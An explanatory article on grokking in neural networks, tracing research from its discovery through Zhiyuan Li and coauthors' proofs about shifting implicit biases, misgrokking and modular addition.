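# Zhiyuan Li's theory of grokking and what it implies about sudden jumps in AI capability

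## 2022 to 2023: The discovery of grokking and the circuits behind it

Grokking is a jump in a neural network's accuracy on new examples that comes long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the effect in *Grokking*, after observing it at OpenAI in small networks learning tables of arithmetic. The deep learning theorist Zhiyuan Li and coauthors later gave mathematical accounts of it in two papers, from 2023 and 2024, tracing the jump to a change, partway through training, in the kind of solution that training favours. The effect is of interest beyond arithmetic because large language models sometimes also appear to gain abilities abruptly, and small networks are much easier to analyse.

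### Addition modulo 97

A standard example is addition modulo 97, in which the count starts again at 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 comes to 13. The full addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), the first of Li's two papers, Lyu, Jin and colleagues showed a network 40% of the cells and hid the rest. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. These steps lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's answers on the visible cells are from the right ones. Test accuracy is the share of hidden cells that the network fills in correctly. A network that gets every visible cell right but does badly on the hidden ones has overfitted, in effect memorizing the visible cells.

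This network was still overfitted after a million steps. It got every visible cell right, but on the hidden cells it did about as well as random guessing, which is right one time in 97. Its accuracy on the hidden cells then rose suddenly to 100% between one million and ten million steps.

The jump came later with a larger initialization scale (α), which multiplies the network's starting weights, or a smaller weight decay (λ), a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights during training. With no weight decay, the network still generalized eventually, but without a sharp transition.

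Each of the roughly 5,600 hidden cells could hold any of 97 numbers without changing the fit to the visible cells. Whether the network generalizes therefore depends on which of the many fitting solutions the training procedure arrives at. Theorists call the procedure's tendency to arrive at one kind of solution rather than another its implicit bias.

### The first experiments

Power and colleagues used a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 400,000 weights. The network received each number as an abstract symbol, without its digits or its place in the number order. They compared the task to a Sudoku. Besides addition, they tried subtraction, division, several polynomials and the composition of permutations.

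Their best-known curve comes from a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy neared 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the hidden half barely moved until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They had switched weight decay off for this run to show how late generalization can begin, and the result later posed a problem for explanations that depend on weight decay.

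Such long delays were typical only near the smallest amount of data from which the network could generalize. With more of the table visible, the two accuracy curves rose roughly together. Near this minimum, small reductions in data caused long delays. On a permutation task with 25 to 30% of the table visible, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other adjustments. On the polynomial x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table visible.

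### Inside a network that had grokked

When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers formed a ring. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained the ring's function in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by reverse-engineering the weights of a transformer they had trained on addition modulo 113. The transformer had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They used weight decay and trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted those pairs quickly but generalized only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

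The network adds by rotation. It represents the input *a* as an angle *wa* on a circle, stored as a sine and a cosine, where *w* = 2πk/113 for some whole number *k*. It does the same for *b*. The attention and neuron layers then combine the two through the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine, which together give the angle of the sum. Adding 113 to a number brings the angle back to the same place, so the "modulo" takes care of itself. For each candidate answer *c*, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.

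With only one frequency, too many wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. With *k* = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. This network used five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and networks trained from other random starts used different sets of three or four.

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by ablation, which means deleting a component and measuring the effect. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, as if the rest were noise. They also identified ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing only these raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which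 is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. It is hard to see how both results could hold if the network were doing something else.

Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for early signs of it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They built two progress measures, internal quantities that change gradually while test accuracy stays flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead of memorization.

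Training fell into three phases:

- **Memorization**, up to epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the five frequencies were playing no part yet.
- **Circuit formation**, from 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss stayed flat. Excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank, as the rotation circuit (the set of weights that carries out the algorithm) gradually took over on the training pairs.
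- **Cleanup**, from 9,400 to 14,000. Weight decay removed what remained of the memorized answers, and only now did test loss drop.

So the visible jump came after the mechanism had already formed in the network. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to foresee abrupt changes, but Nanda and colleagues could choose what to measure because they had already seen the finished network. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come. Five runs from different random starts all finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400 and then grokked at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from late 2026, still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of progress measures, but notes that researchers typically derive such measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages.

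### The Goldilocks zone

Describing the phases of training does not explain why training would abandon a solution that already fits the data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, tried to explain this using the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights as the square root of the sum of their squares. They drew on an observation by Stanislav Fort and Adam Scherlis to propose that good solutions lie in a shell of moderate norm, the "Goldilocks zone".

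Their explanation uses two curves, both plotted against the norm of the weights. The first is the lowest training loss achievable at each norm. It is L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The second is the test loss of those same solutions, which is U-shaped with its bottom in the zone. A network that starts with oversized weights quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits the training data but lies outside the zone. The training loss is nearly flat there, so weight decay is the main thing still moving the weights. It shrinks them exponentially, so going from a starting norm w₀ to the zone at w_c takes about ln(w₀/w_c)/λ, where λ is the weight decay. Halving the weight decay should double this time, and on modular addition this held across roughly two orders of magnitude.

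The idea also let them produce grokking deliberately. They cut a standard set of handwritten digits from 60,000 training images to 1,000, enlarged the starting weights, and got delayed generalization. They also saw delays with movie reviews and molecules, though the jump on the reviews was less sharp. When they held a transformer's weight norm fixed at a small value while it learned modular addition, the delay almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the norm helps cause the delay.

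It does not explain why the zone exists. Lyu and colleagues pointed out that many common networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c to a fixed power L. This scaling keeps the candidate answers in the same order, so the accuracy does not change. Such a network can represent the same classifiers at every norm, so the norm alone cannot separate good solutions from bad ones. Slides on the same work from Microsoft (2024) also raise the question of what determines the zone's norm.

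Later measurements are mixed. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), the norm at grokking varied by only 1 to 2% as the share of the table used for training rose from 30% to 65%. But it changed with weight decay and grew with the modulus, from 42 at modulus 29 to 67 at modulus 97, so each set-up has its own zone. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compared two networks of equal depth on training sets of different sizes. The networks generalized quite differently even though their norms fell along nearly the same smooth path, so a network can evidently reach a given norm without generalizing.

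### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, also started from weight norm, but asked how large an output each circuit produces for a given norm. A network gives every candidate answer a raw score, called its logit. Even at perfect training accuracy, the usual loss keeps falling as the right answer's logit grows. Larger logits ordinarily require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. An efficient circuit produces large logits from small weights.

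Grokking then requires both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and the generalizing one must be more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorizes first because that is quicker, and training then gradually shifts weight to the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues built a toy simulation with these properties and observed grokking. Test loss never fell when they made the generalizing circuit less efficient, and it fell at once when they let both circuits learn at the same speed.

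The account can be tested by changing the size of the training set. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each new example, while a circuit that performs the addition needs no more to handle new sums. Below some critical amount of data, memorizing should therefore take less weight, and a network that has already grokked should go back to it. Varma and colleagues predicted this "ungrokking" before they looked for it. They trained one-layer transformers on the whole table for addition modulo 113, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a threshold size, test accuracy collapsed to near zero. The threshold was sharp and, as they had also predicted, did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

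The evidence is weaker for "semi-grokking", a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are evenly matched. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended that way, and one example stopped at 83% accuracy. The researchers acknowledged that the theory allows this outcome without requiring it, and they suspected that many of these runs would have grokked fully given more time. Ungrokking is more persuasive because either of its two predictions could easily have failed.

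Varma and colleagues argued that the Goldilocks account fits within their own, because oversized starting weights are one way to make the generalizing circuit slow to learn. They expected the slowness in arithmetic tasks to have a different cause, which they could not identify.

They also conceded that their explanation relies on weight decay, although grokking can happen without it, as in the original division curve. They guessed that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect. The evidence on this point is less contradictory than it looks, partly because people use the word "grokking" differently. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularization. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a forum discussion with Kaarel, Dmitry called the need for explicit regularization a myth, since well-designed networks often generalized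 suddenly without any. But Dmitry was counting any sudden generalization, even when it came before the network had fitted half its training data. Kaarel kept to the original sense, in which the jump must come long after the network fits its training data. Most of Dmitry's examples don't meet that standard, though the division curve does.

### Li and the two gaps

Zhiyuan Li studies implicit bias, optimization and why large networks generalize. Li completed a doctorate at Princeton in 2022 under Sanjeev Arora, spent a year at Stanford, and joined the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) in 2023. As of October 2026, Li is on leave from TTIC at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In TTIC's *Research Highlight*, Li argued that AI systems will surpass the people who supervise them, leaving humans as "weak supervisors", and asked how people could then steer and trust such systems. In April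 2024, Li and Arora won an OpenAI grant to study the problem, in a round that funded 50 of 2,700 applicants. Li's wording in *Research Highlight* closely follows OpenAI's call for proposals, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, so it may reflect the programme more than a view particular to Li. Li does not appear to have publicly connected grokking with AI safety.

In 2023, Lyu and colleagues, including Li, identified two gaps in the work on grokking. First, nobody had rigorously proved that grokking occurs in a neural network. The evidence consisted of experiments and intuition, and the simulation by Varma and colleagues used fixed lookup tables instead of learned circuits. Second, nobody had explained quantitatively why the change is often sharp. The Goldilocks formula gives a waiting time but not how long the jump itself should last. Varma and colleagues attributed the sharpness to a lack of circuits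 halfway between memorizing and generalizing, which is plausible but not quantified. It took a proof about the timing of the switch to show why test accuracy need not rise gradually even if weight decay shrinks the weights smoothly.

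## 2023 to 2024: The proof that generalization can come late and abruptly

Lyu and colleagues posted their proof in November 2023, and it appeared at ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Their idea is that the implicit bias changes during training. If the solution it favours early generalizes badly and the one it favours later generalizes well, the network groks. The hard part was proving that the change comes late and happens quickly.

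### The setting

The main theorem covers smooth homogeneous networks. The power L, which sets how fast the output grows with the weights, is 2 for a typical two-layer network. Lyu and colleagues started from a fixed set of weights θ₀, chosen so that the untrained network outputs zero for every input, and multiplied these weights by a very large α. The weight decay λ is small but not zero, and shrinks as a power of 1/α as α grows.

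They analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that the weights θ move continuously in time t:

dθ/dt = −(gradient of the training loss) − λθ

The first term improves the fit and the second is weight decay. For classification, they considered only two classes and replaced the usual logistic loss with the simpler exponential loss, which behaves the same way once the network is confident.

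These conditions exclude the modular addition network that motivated the work. It chose among 97 answers, and its 1,024 hidden neurons used the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero and so is not smooth. Lyu and colleagues thought a more technical argument could deal with the kink. The addition runs still suggested which limit to study, since a large α and a small λ made the delay longest. When they raised α, to as much as 100, they initialized the output layer to zero because huge random outputs made training unstable. Weight decay above a fairly small value overwhelmed the training loss, and even training accuracy eventually collapsed.

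### The long wait

Weight decay alone shrinks the starting weights αθ₀ exponentially, to αe^(−λt)θ₀ at time t. The factor αe^(−λt) reaches 1 when t = (1/λ) ln α, which is essentially the waiting time from the Goldilocks account. The proof had to show that the weights do little except shrink until nearly that time, even though the network fits every training example long before.

Homogeneity makes this possible. Write s for the current scale αe^(−λt), and write the weights as s(θ₀ + δ), where δ is the small change in their direction. The output for an input x is then

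f(x) ≈ s^L × (g(x) · δ)

where g(x) is the gradient of the output at θ₀, a list of how sensitive the output is to each weight. There is no other term of this size because the network with weights θ₀ outputs zero. The factor s^L acts as an amplifier. In a two-layer network with s = 100, it is 10,000, so a δ of around one ten-thousandth can change the output by about 1. The network can fit the data while its weights hardly turn at all.

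The approximation is also linear in δ, so the list g(x) serves as a fixed set of features, and training only sets how much each feature counts. This is the kernel regime, which theorists had already studied in networks whose weights barely change. Hu, one of the coauthors, explained in the talk *Toward Demystifying Grokking* that this condition fails here because weight decay changes the weights a great deal. The proof therefore has to track their size and direction separately.

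Many linear classifiers on these features would fit the training examples. Lyu and colleagues proved that the network approaches the one with the largest margin, meaning the one whose decision boundary is farthest from the nearest training example. The kernel support vector machine, a standard older method, finds the same classifier. More exactly, for any fixed c between 0 and 1, the network's rescaled output at time (1 − c)(1/λ) ln α converges to that classifier's output as α goes to infinity.

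### The switch

When s is no longer large, the amplifier gives out. The weights must now change direction to keep fitting the data, and the features change with them, which puts the network in the rich regime. Since weight decay still penalizes size, training favours small weights that classify every example with room to spare:

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here yᵢ is the correct label, +1 or −1. This too amounts to maximizing a margin, but now over everything the network can represent.

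The proof that training reaches a KKT point of the margin problem, a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum, is fairly short. By the end of the kernel regime, the training loss plus the weight decay penalty is already tiny, about the size of λ apart from logarithmic factors. Under gradient flow this total can only fall, at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. Because the total is so small and can't go below zero, the gradient can't stay large, so it must become very small at some moment in the next stretch of training. At that moment the gradients of the loss and the penalty almost cancel, which in the limit gives a KKT point.

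For any c above 0, the network comes close to the direction of a KKT point at some moment between (1/λ) ln α and (1 + c)(1/λ) ln α. A companion theorem for regression, where the network predicts numbers, has the same timing, but the late solution is a KKT point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that fit every example exactly.

The theorem guarantees its result only "at some moment." As Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) pointed out in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, the guarantee does not cover what the network does afterwards. A KKT point may also be a poor solution, which matters in both examples below.

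The proof clears up one puzzle about the Goldilocks zone, which is why the weight norm matters when a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm. In this setting, the norm controls how much the direction of the weights must change to fit the data, and therefore which classifier training finds.

### How sharp is "sharp"?

The constant c can be as small as one likes. In Hu's example, the network is still a kernel classifier at 0.999 times (ln α)/λ and has reached a KKT point by 1.001 times (ln α)/λ.

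Lyu and colleagues explained on their poster that the last stage is very short compared with the time the weights take to shrink. It may still take a great many steps, and more as λ gets smaller.

The proportion probably also shrinks slowly as α grows. Boursier and colleagues studied regression without assuming a homogeneous network or large starting weights, and proved that after fitting the data, the weights drift through the zero-loss solutions towards smaller norms over a time of order 1/λ. If the switch in Lyu and colleagues' setting takes about that long too, it occupies roughly 1/ln α of the wait, which is 43% for α = 10 and 7% for α = 1,000,000. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that nobody should expect to see 0.999 and 1.001 in a network of practical size.

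The dependence on λ has held up better. With a learning rate of η, training for time t takes t/η steps, so the number of steps before the transition should be proportional to 1/(ηλ). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) tested this on 7,560 small networks learning addition modulo 23, with different learning rates and weight decays. The time to the transition followed the predicted scaling across the region where networks grokked.

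### Three coordinates out of 100,000

The first worked example is a classification task in which almost all the input is irrelevant. Each example is a list of 100,000 entries, all +1 or −1, and the label depends on only three of them. The network sees 256 examples. It is a "diagonal linear network", about the simplest model that has both a kernel and a rich regime:

f(x) = Σ (uₖ² − vₖ²) xₖ

It multiplies each entry xₖ by an effective weight wₖ = uₖ² − vₖ². All the u's and v's start equal, so every effective weight starts at zero.

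In the kernel regime, the network finds the linear classifier with the largest margin for a given L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared effective weights. Spreading weight across many coordinates lowers this norm. For example, dividing a weight of 1 equally among 100 coordinates reduces the norm from 1 to 0.1. The early solution therefore tends to rely a little on many irrelevant coordinates.

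Later, training favours small u's and v's. For a given effective weight wₖ, the sum of squares uₖ² + vₖ² is smallest when either uₖ or vₖ is zero, and it then equals |wₖ|. Adding these up gives the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Spreading a weight across several coordinates doesn't reduce the L1 norm, so the solution with the smallest norm tends to use few coordinates, which suits a task where only three matter.

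Lyu and colleagues also estimated how many examples are enough for each solution to generalize. If k of the d coordinates are relevant, the estimate is on the order of k² ln d for the L1 solution and kd for the L2 solution. Ignoring constants, these come to about 100 and 300,000 here. Fewer examples might also be enough, so the estimates don't prove that the L2 solution fails with 256, but the experiment showed that it does. The network fitted the training set quickly but generalized badly, and much later its test accuracy rose sharply to 100%.

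The theorem does not fully explain this run. Lyu and colleagues proved that the network reaches a KKT point, but not that this point is the L1 solution, and this network has many bad KKT points. If uₖ and vₖ are both zero, the gradient for that coordinate is also zero, so the coordinate satisfies the first-order conditions. One can therefore fit the 256 examples using only several hundred irrelevant coordinates, with the smallest possible weight norm, and get a KKT point that ignores all three relevant ones. Lyu and colleagues believed that existing work on diagonal networks could help close this gap, but for now the evidence that training avoids the bad points is experimental.

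The timing formula doesn't apply to the run either. The starting weights had a total norm of 128, but there were 200,000 of them, so each was only about 0.29. This makes α less than 1 and ln α negative. The run is good evidence for the change of bias but provides little evidence about when it should happen.

### Misgrokking

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the late solution is better. To show this, Lyu and colleagues built a task that suits the L2 solution. They drew a random direction, labelled points by which side of it they fell on, and pushed the two classes far apart along it. A random direction depends a little on every coordinate, so a solution that relies on only a few coordinates will miss most of it.

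They trained the same kind of network on 32 of these points. It soon reached 100% accuracy on the training and test data. After much longer training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, about what guessing would give. They called this misgrokking.

The experiment that produced the collapse is their most useful test of the theory, because the theory predicts the collapse as naturally as it predicts grokking. An account in which longer training or smaller weights always help would have failed to predict it.

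*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes another kind of late collapse. A network trained on images of handwritten digits grokked at around a million steps and later lost much of its test accuracy, while its training accuracy stayed essentially perfect. This "anti-grokking" was more severe without weight decay, so it probably has a different cause from misgrokking, which is driven by weight decay.

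### Filling in a multiplication table

The second worked example is a regression task. Lyu and colleagues took a 97 × 97 multiplication table, scaled down so that every entry was below 1, and trained a network on 5% of it, or about 470 entries. The network represents the whole table as W = UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are 97 × 97 matrices of weights. Both start as α times the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

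In the kernel regime, the network fills every blank with zero. From this starting point, a small change to the entry in row i and column j of W depends only on the weights in that position and its mirror image across the diagonal. The network therefore acts as a lookup table, where learning 3 × 5 also gives it 5 × 3 but doesn't help with any other entry.

Small weights in U and V later favour a W of low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of only a few patterns. A multiplication table has the lowest possible rank, 1, because every row is a multiple of the same row. The poster by Lyu and colleagues illustrates the two phases with a 3 × 3 table:

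| Visible entries | Early solution | Late solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ? 3 | 1 0 3 | 1 2 3 |
| ? ? 6 | 0 0 6 | 2 4 6 |
| 3 6 ? | 3 6 0 | 3 6 9 |

The late solution here is the only way to fill in the blanks with rank 1. The picture is idealized, because with so few entries visible, the solution with the smallest weights would have 5 in the last cell instead of 9. Small weights are a proxy for low rank, and favoring them reliably recovers the right table only when enough entries are visible.

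In the 97 × 97 experiment, with α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the training loss reached its minimum after about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped sharply only after about a million. The formula gives ln 10/(0.1 × 0.0001), or about 230,000 steps, which is too low by a factor of about four.

This does not contradict the theorem, which describes the limit as α goes to infinity. If the true wait is (ln α + C)/(ηλ) for some constant C, then C becomes negligible beside ln α as α grows. But at α = 10, ln α is only 2.3, and each unit of C adds 100,000 steps here, so a C of 7 or 8 would account for the whole difference. At realistic values of α, the formula predicts how the wait changes with λ better than it predicts the wait itself.

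More of this example is proved than of the sparse one. Lyu and colleagues showed that the loss with weight decay has no bad local minima in this problem, and that every saddle point has a way down. With a little random noise added to the starting weights, gradient flow therefore almost surely ends at the global optimum, which is close to the true table if enough entries are visible. Two gaps remain:

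- **Timing.** The proof gives no deadline for reaching the global optimum. The theorem about the switch has a deadline but guarantees only a KKT point.
- **Data.** The recovery result needs on the order of d ln² d visible entries, which is about 2,000 for d = 97 without the constants. The experiment succeeded with about 470.

### Two gentler transitions

Lyu and colleagues acknowledged that large starting weights and small weight decay may not be the only cause of such a change. In an appendix, they described two other ways grokking can occur, both with a less abrupt transition. They did not study how to shorten the delay.

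Earlier theorems had established that, even without weight decay, gradient flow on a homogeneous classifier approaches a KKT point of the margin problem, because increasing the margin keeps lowering the loss after the network has fitted every example. But this happens extremely slowly, so Lyu and colleagues increased the learning rate as the loss fell when they trained a modular addition network without weight decay. Test accuracy climbed from about zero to 100% between t = 10^100 and t = 10^10,000, where t is the continuous time of gradient flow.

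This makes it harder to explain the original division curve, which Power and colleagues also obtained without weight decay. Their network needed only about a million steps, so the margin's slow growth is unlikely to be the whole reason.

The other route is label noise, which Zhiyuan Li had already analysed before the grokking proof. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on a few examples at a time, with a small new random error added to the correct answer at every step. In a large network, the solutions with zero loss form a continuous surface. Once the weights reach this surface, the noise keeps pushing them off it and the loss pulls them back. These pushes average out to zero, but their second-order effect slowly moves the weights along the surface towards flatter regions, where small changes to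 the weights raise the loss less. The drift per step is proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, so it takes on the order of 1/η² steps to move the weights noticeably.

Li and colleagues applied this to regression with the same diagonal network and a target that depends on only a few coordinates. In the kernel regime, ordinary gradient descent has an expected test loss of at least 1 − n/d times the loss from always answering zero, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of coordinates. With 256 examples and 100,000 coordinates, the expected loss is at least 99.7% of the loss from always answering zero, so the network has learned almost nothing useful. With label noise and a small enough learning rate, the drift carries the network out of the kernel regime from almost any starting weights, and the number of examples it needs to recover the target grows only with the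 logarithm of d.

In this case the proof shows that the network reaches a solution that generalizes, which the weight decay theorem does not show for the sparse task. The transition is less sharp, however. The network is still at the poor solution after 1/η^a steps for any a between 1 and 2, and begins to leave it only when a reaches 2. Going from a = 1.9 to a = 2 doubles the number of steps when η = 0.001 and quadruples it when η = 0.000001. With weight decay, the corresponding ratio can be arbitrarily close to 1.

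Weight decay is therefore one of several things that can end the early phase. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives another model in which generalization comes late without weight decay. Of the three routes Lyu and colleagues described, weight decay has the sharpest proven switch. They did not prove that the switch leads to the right answer in modular addition, and Hu ended the talk by listing transformers and modular arithmetic among the open questions.

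## 2024 to 2026: Modular addition and tests of the explanation

Li's second paper on grokking addressed modular addition, which the first proof had left open. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) asked why so many kinds of network memorize the addition table before they learn to add. The networks' kernels might all happen to share a weakness, or the task itself might make every kernel fail.

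They analysed a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs, which avoids the kink in the ReLU function. In the classification version, the network receives a pair (a, b) and picks the sum from p candidates, where p is the modulus. In the regression version, it receives a triple (a, b, c) and should output p if c is the correct sum and 0 otherwise. There are p² possible pairs and p³ possible triples.

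### Why memorization comes first

The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and its starting weights are drawn at random in the same way for every symbol. Suppose someone renames the numbers, so that 3 becomes 58 and 58 becomes 12, with separate renamings for the first input, the second input and the answer. The addition table now looks scrambled, but on average the network learns any such scrambled table exactly as well as true addition.

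This is not necessarily a problem for a learner that can adapt its features to the table it is trained on, but a kernel method fixes its features before seeing any data. With n training examples, its output is a weighted sum of n fixed functions, one for each example. In the regression version, the scrambled tables are spread across a space of about p³ dimensions. The n functions span only n of those dimensions, so on average they can capture about n/p³ of a table.

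By this rough count, a kernel method that sees 40% of the triples can remove about 40% of the squared error. It could do as well by memorizing those triples and giving the same answer to all the others. The theorem gives a weaker bound. If the method sees less than some fixed fraction of all the triples, its expected squared error is at least half of what the network would get by always answering zero. Mohamadi and colleagues proved the same for classification, with a fixed fraction of all the pairs.

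They also proved that, for regression, the starting kernel of a moderately wide network can fit every training example. So the network can memorize without changing its features, but it can't generalize that way.

### How much data is enough

A network may need far less data once its features can change. For this case, Mohamadi and colleagues measured the network's size by its largest single weight, whereas Lyu and colleagues had used the L2 norm. Grokking is most pronounced with the AdamW optimizer, and Xie and Li had proved that AdamW can converge only to KKT points of a problem that limits the largest weight.

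Their classification theorem applies to a network that fits its training pairs with close to the largest possible margin for the size of its weights. Such a network generalizes from roughly p^(5/3) of the p² pairs. For p = 97, that is about 2,050 of 9,409 pairs, or 22%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

That figure is a better guide to how the number of pairs needed grows with p than to the number itself. With the same simplifications, the bound on the error for n pairs is √(p^(5/3)/n), so guaranteeing an error below 10% takes 100 times p^(5/3) pairs, which is more than the whole table unless p exceeds a million. In the experiments, networks generalized from just twice p^(5/3) pairs, so the growth rate looks right even though the bound is very loose.

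Nobody has proved that training reaches a solution of the required kind. An earlier theorem shows that with a small enough penalty on the largest weight, the best possible weights have nearly the largest margin, but gradient descent might not find those weights. Mohamadi and colleagues also cited the result that gradient descent on a homogeneous classifier approaches a KKT point of the margin problem, but that result concerns the L2 norm, while their theorem requires a large margin relative to the largest weight. For the same reason, one cannot simply combine their theorem with the one by Lyu and colleagues to prove that modular addition groks. Mohamadi and colleagues instead checked experimentally that the largest weight in their trained networks met the theorem's requirement of not growing with p.

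The lower bound is also limited to squared error, and a network can have a large squared error while still ranking the right answer first every time. Mohamadi and colleagues conjectured that a similar bound holds for accuracy but did not prove it.

### Measuring the kernel

If the explanation is right, a network's kernel should stay nearly constant until the network has memorized its training data. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by comparing the kernel during training with the kernel at the start. In classification, the kernel barely changed until the network fitted the training pairs, then changed drastically. In regression, the change after overfitting was larger by orders of magnitude. A one-layer transformer behaved like the two-layer classifier, which matters because the symmetry argument also applies to transformers with small modifications.

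They also tried to prevent the early memorization. A network with very small starting weights has to grow them a lot before it can fit anything, and this growth takes it out of the kernel regime. As they reduced the starting weights, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank and finally disappeared. But both accuracies rose more slowly, and the network took longer to generalize than it had with larger starting weights.

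Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues had proposed the same transition in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2024), where "lazy" means the kernel regime. As Mohamadi and colleagues summarize it, the transition produces grokking only when the training set is large enough for the network to generalize but not so large that generalizing is easy. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this on polynomial regression by rescaling the network's output to control the rate of feature learning, which is a rougher test than measuring the kernel.

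### What changes during the plateau

The circuit account and the implicit bias account differ on what happens during the long plateau in test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation circuit in the transformer they studied grew through most of the plateau. In the limit that Lyu and colleagues analysed, the weights do little but shrink for almost all of it, and useful features appear only in a short period at the end.

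In the first picture, someone who knew what to look for could anticipate the jump by watching the new mechanism grow. In the second, there is almost no mechanism to find until just before the jump, and the main warning is the shrinking norm.

The kernel measurements don't show which picture is right, because they compare the time before memorization with the time after it. Both may be accurate, for different networks. The very late switch occurs in the limit of huge starting weights and tiny weight decay. A network far from that limit could leave the kernel regime soon after memorizing, then spend the rest of the plateau building its circuit.

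The two accounts agree much more closely about the end of training. To prove that a suitable solution exists, Mohamadi and colleagues built one by hand from the same kind of waves that Nanda and colleagues had found. It has 8p neurons and no weight larger than 1. A preference for small weights should therefore favour solutions like the rotation circuit, which is close to what Varma and colleagues meant by an efficient circuit. But training need not find this exact network. Andrey Gromov had claimed that gradient descent finds a similar hand-built solution, but Mohamadi and colleagues reported that in their experience it did not seem to.

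### Does the norm have to fall?

Several later experiments produced grokking without weight decay or with a rising weight norm. The most informative came from *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025), which found that rounding errors caused many failures to grok.

Networks usually turn their logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit leads all the others by about 16, the computed probability is therefore exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0. The gradient for the right answer also becomes 0, and that example has almost no further effect on training.

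Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and counted how many examples had reached this state. Generalization stopped when the errors began, which happened sooner in 32-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit. When the networks trained on 40% of the pairs, the errors began before test accuracy had improved. They then replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. With this change, the same kind of network grokked without weight decay, while its norm rose substantially.

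This helps explain the conflicting reports about weight decay. The errors come later when there is more training data, so a network trained on half the table may generalize before the errors stop it, while one trained on 30% of the table does not.

Rounding errors explain why some networks never grok. Prieto and colleagues attributed the delay itself to the growth of the logits. Once a homogeneous network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by enlarging all its weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the direction that enlarges the weights reached up to 0.9, where 1 is perfect alignment. When they removed that part of the gradient at every step, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no period of overfitting.

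This does not refute the norm-based accounts, because removing that part of the gradient also prevents most of the growth in the norm, and Liu and colleagues had nearly eliminated the delay by holding the norm fixed. Prieto and colleagues also accept that lazy training is an important part of why large starting weights delay generalization.

In another experiment, they changed only the inputs, giving each number a random 14-bit code instead of its own symbol. Training and test accuracy then rose together. They concluded that the delay depends more on how easily the network can memorize than on anything special about modular arithmetic.

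Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties, including the L1 norm of the weights and the nuclear norm, which favours low-rank weight matrices. On addition modulo 97 with 40% of the pairs, each led to grokking, and a weaker penalty meant a longer delay. With the L1 penalty, the network generalized even though the L2 norm rose after memorization.

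They also proved that the two phases occur more generally. For a suitable loss and a weak enough penalty, training first fits the data without moving far from the starting point, then reduces the penalized quantity over a number of steps proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). Whether this improves test results depends on whether the penalty suits the task.

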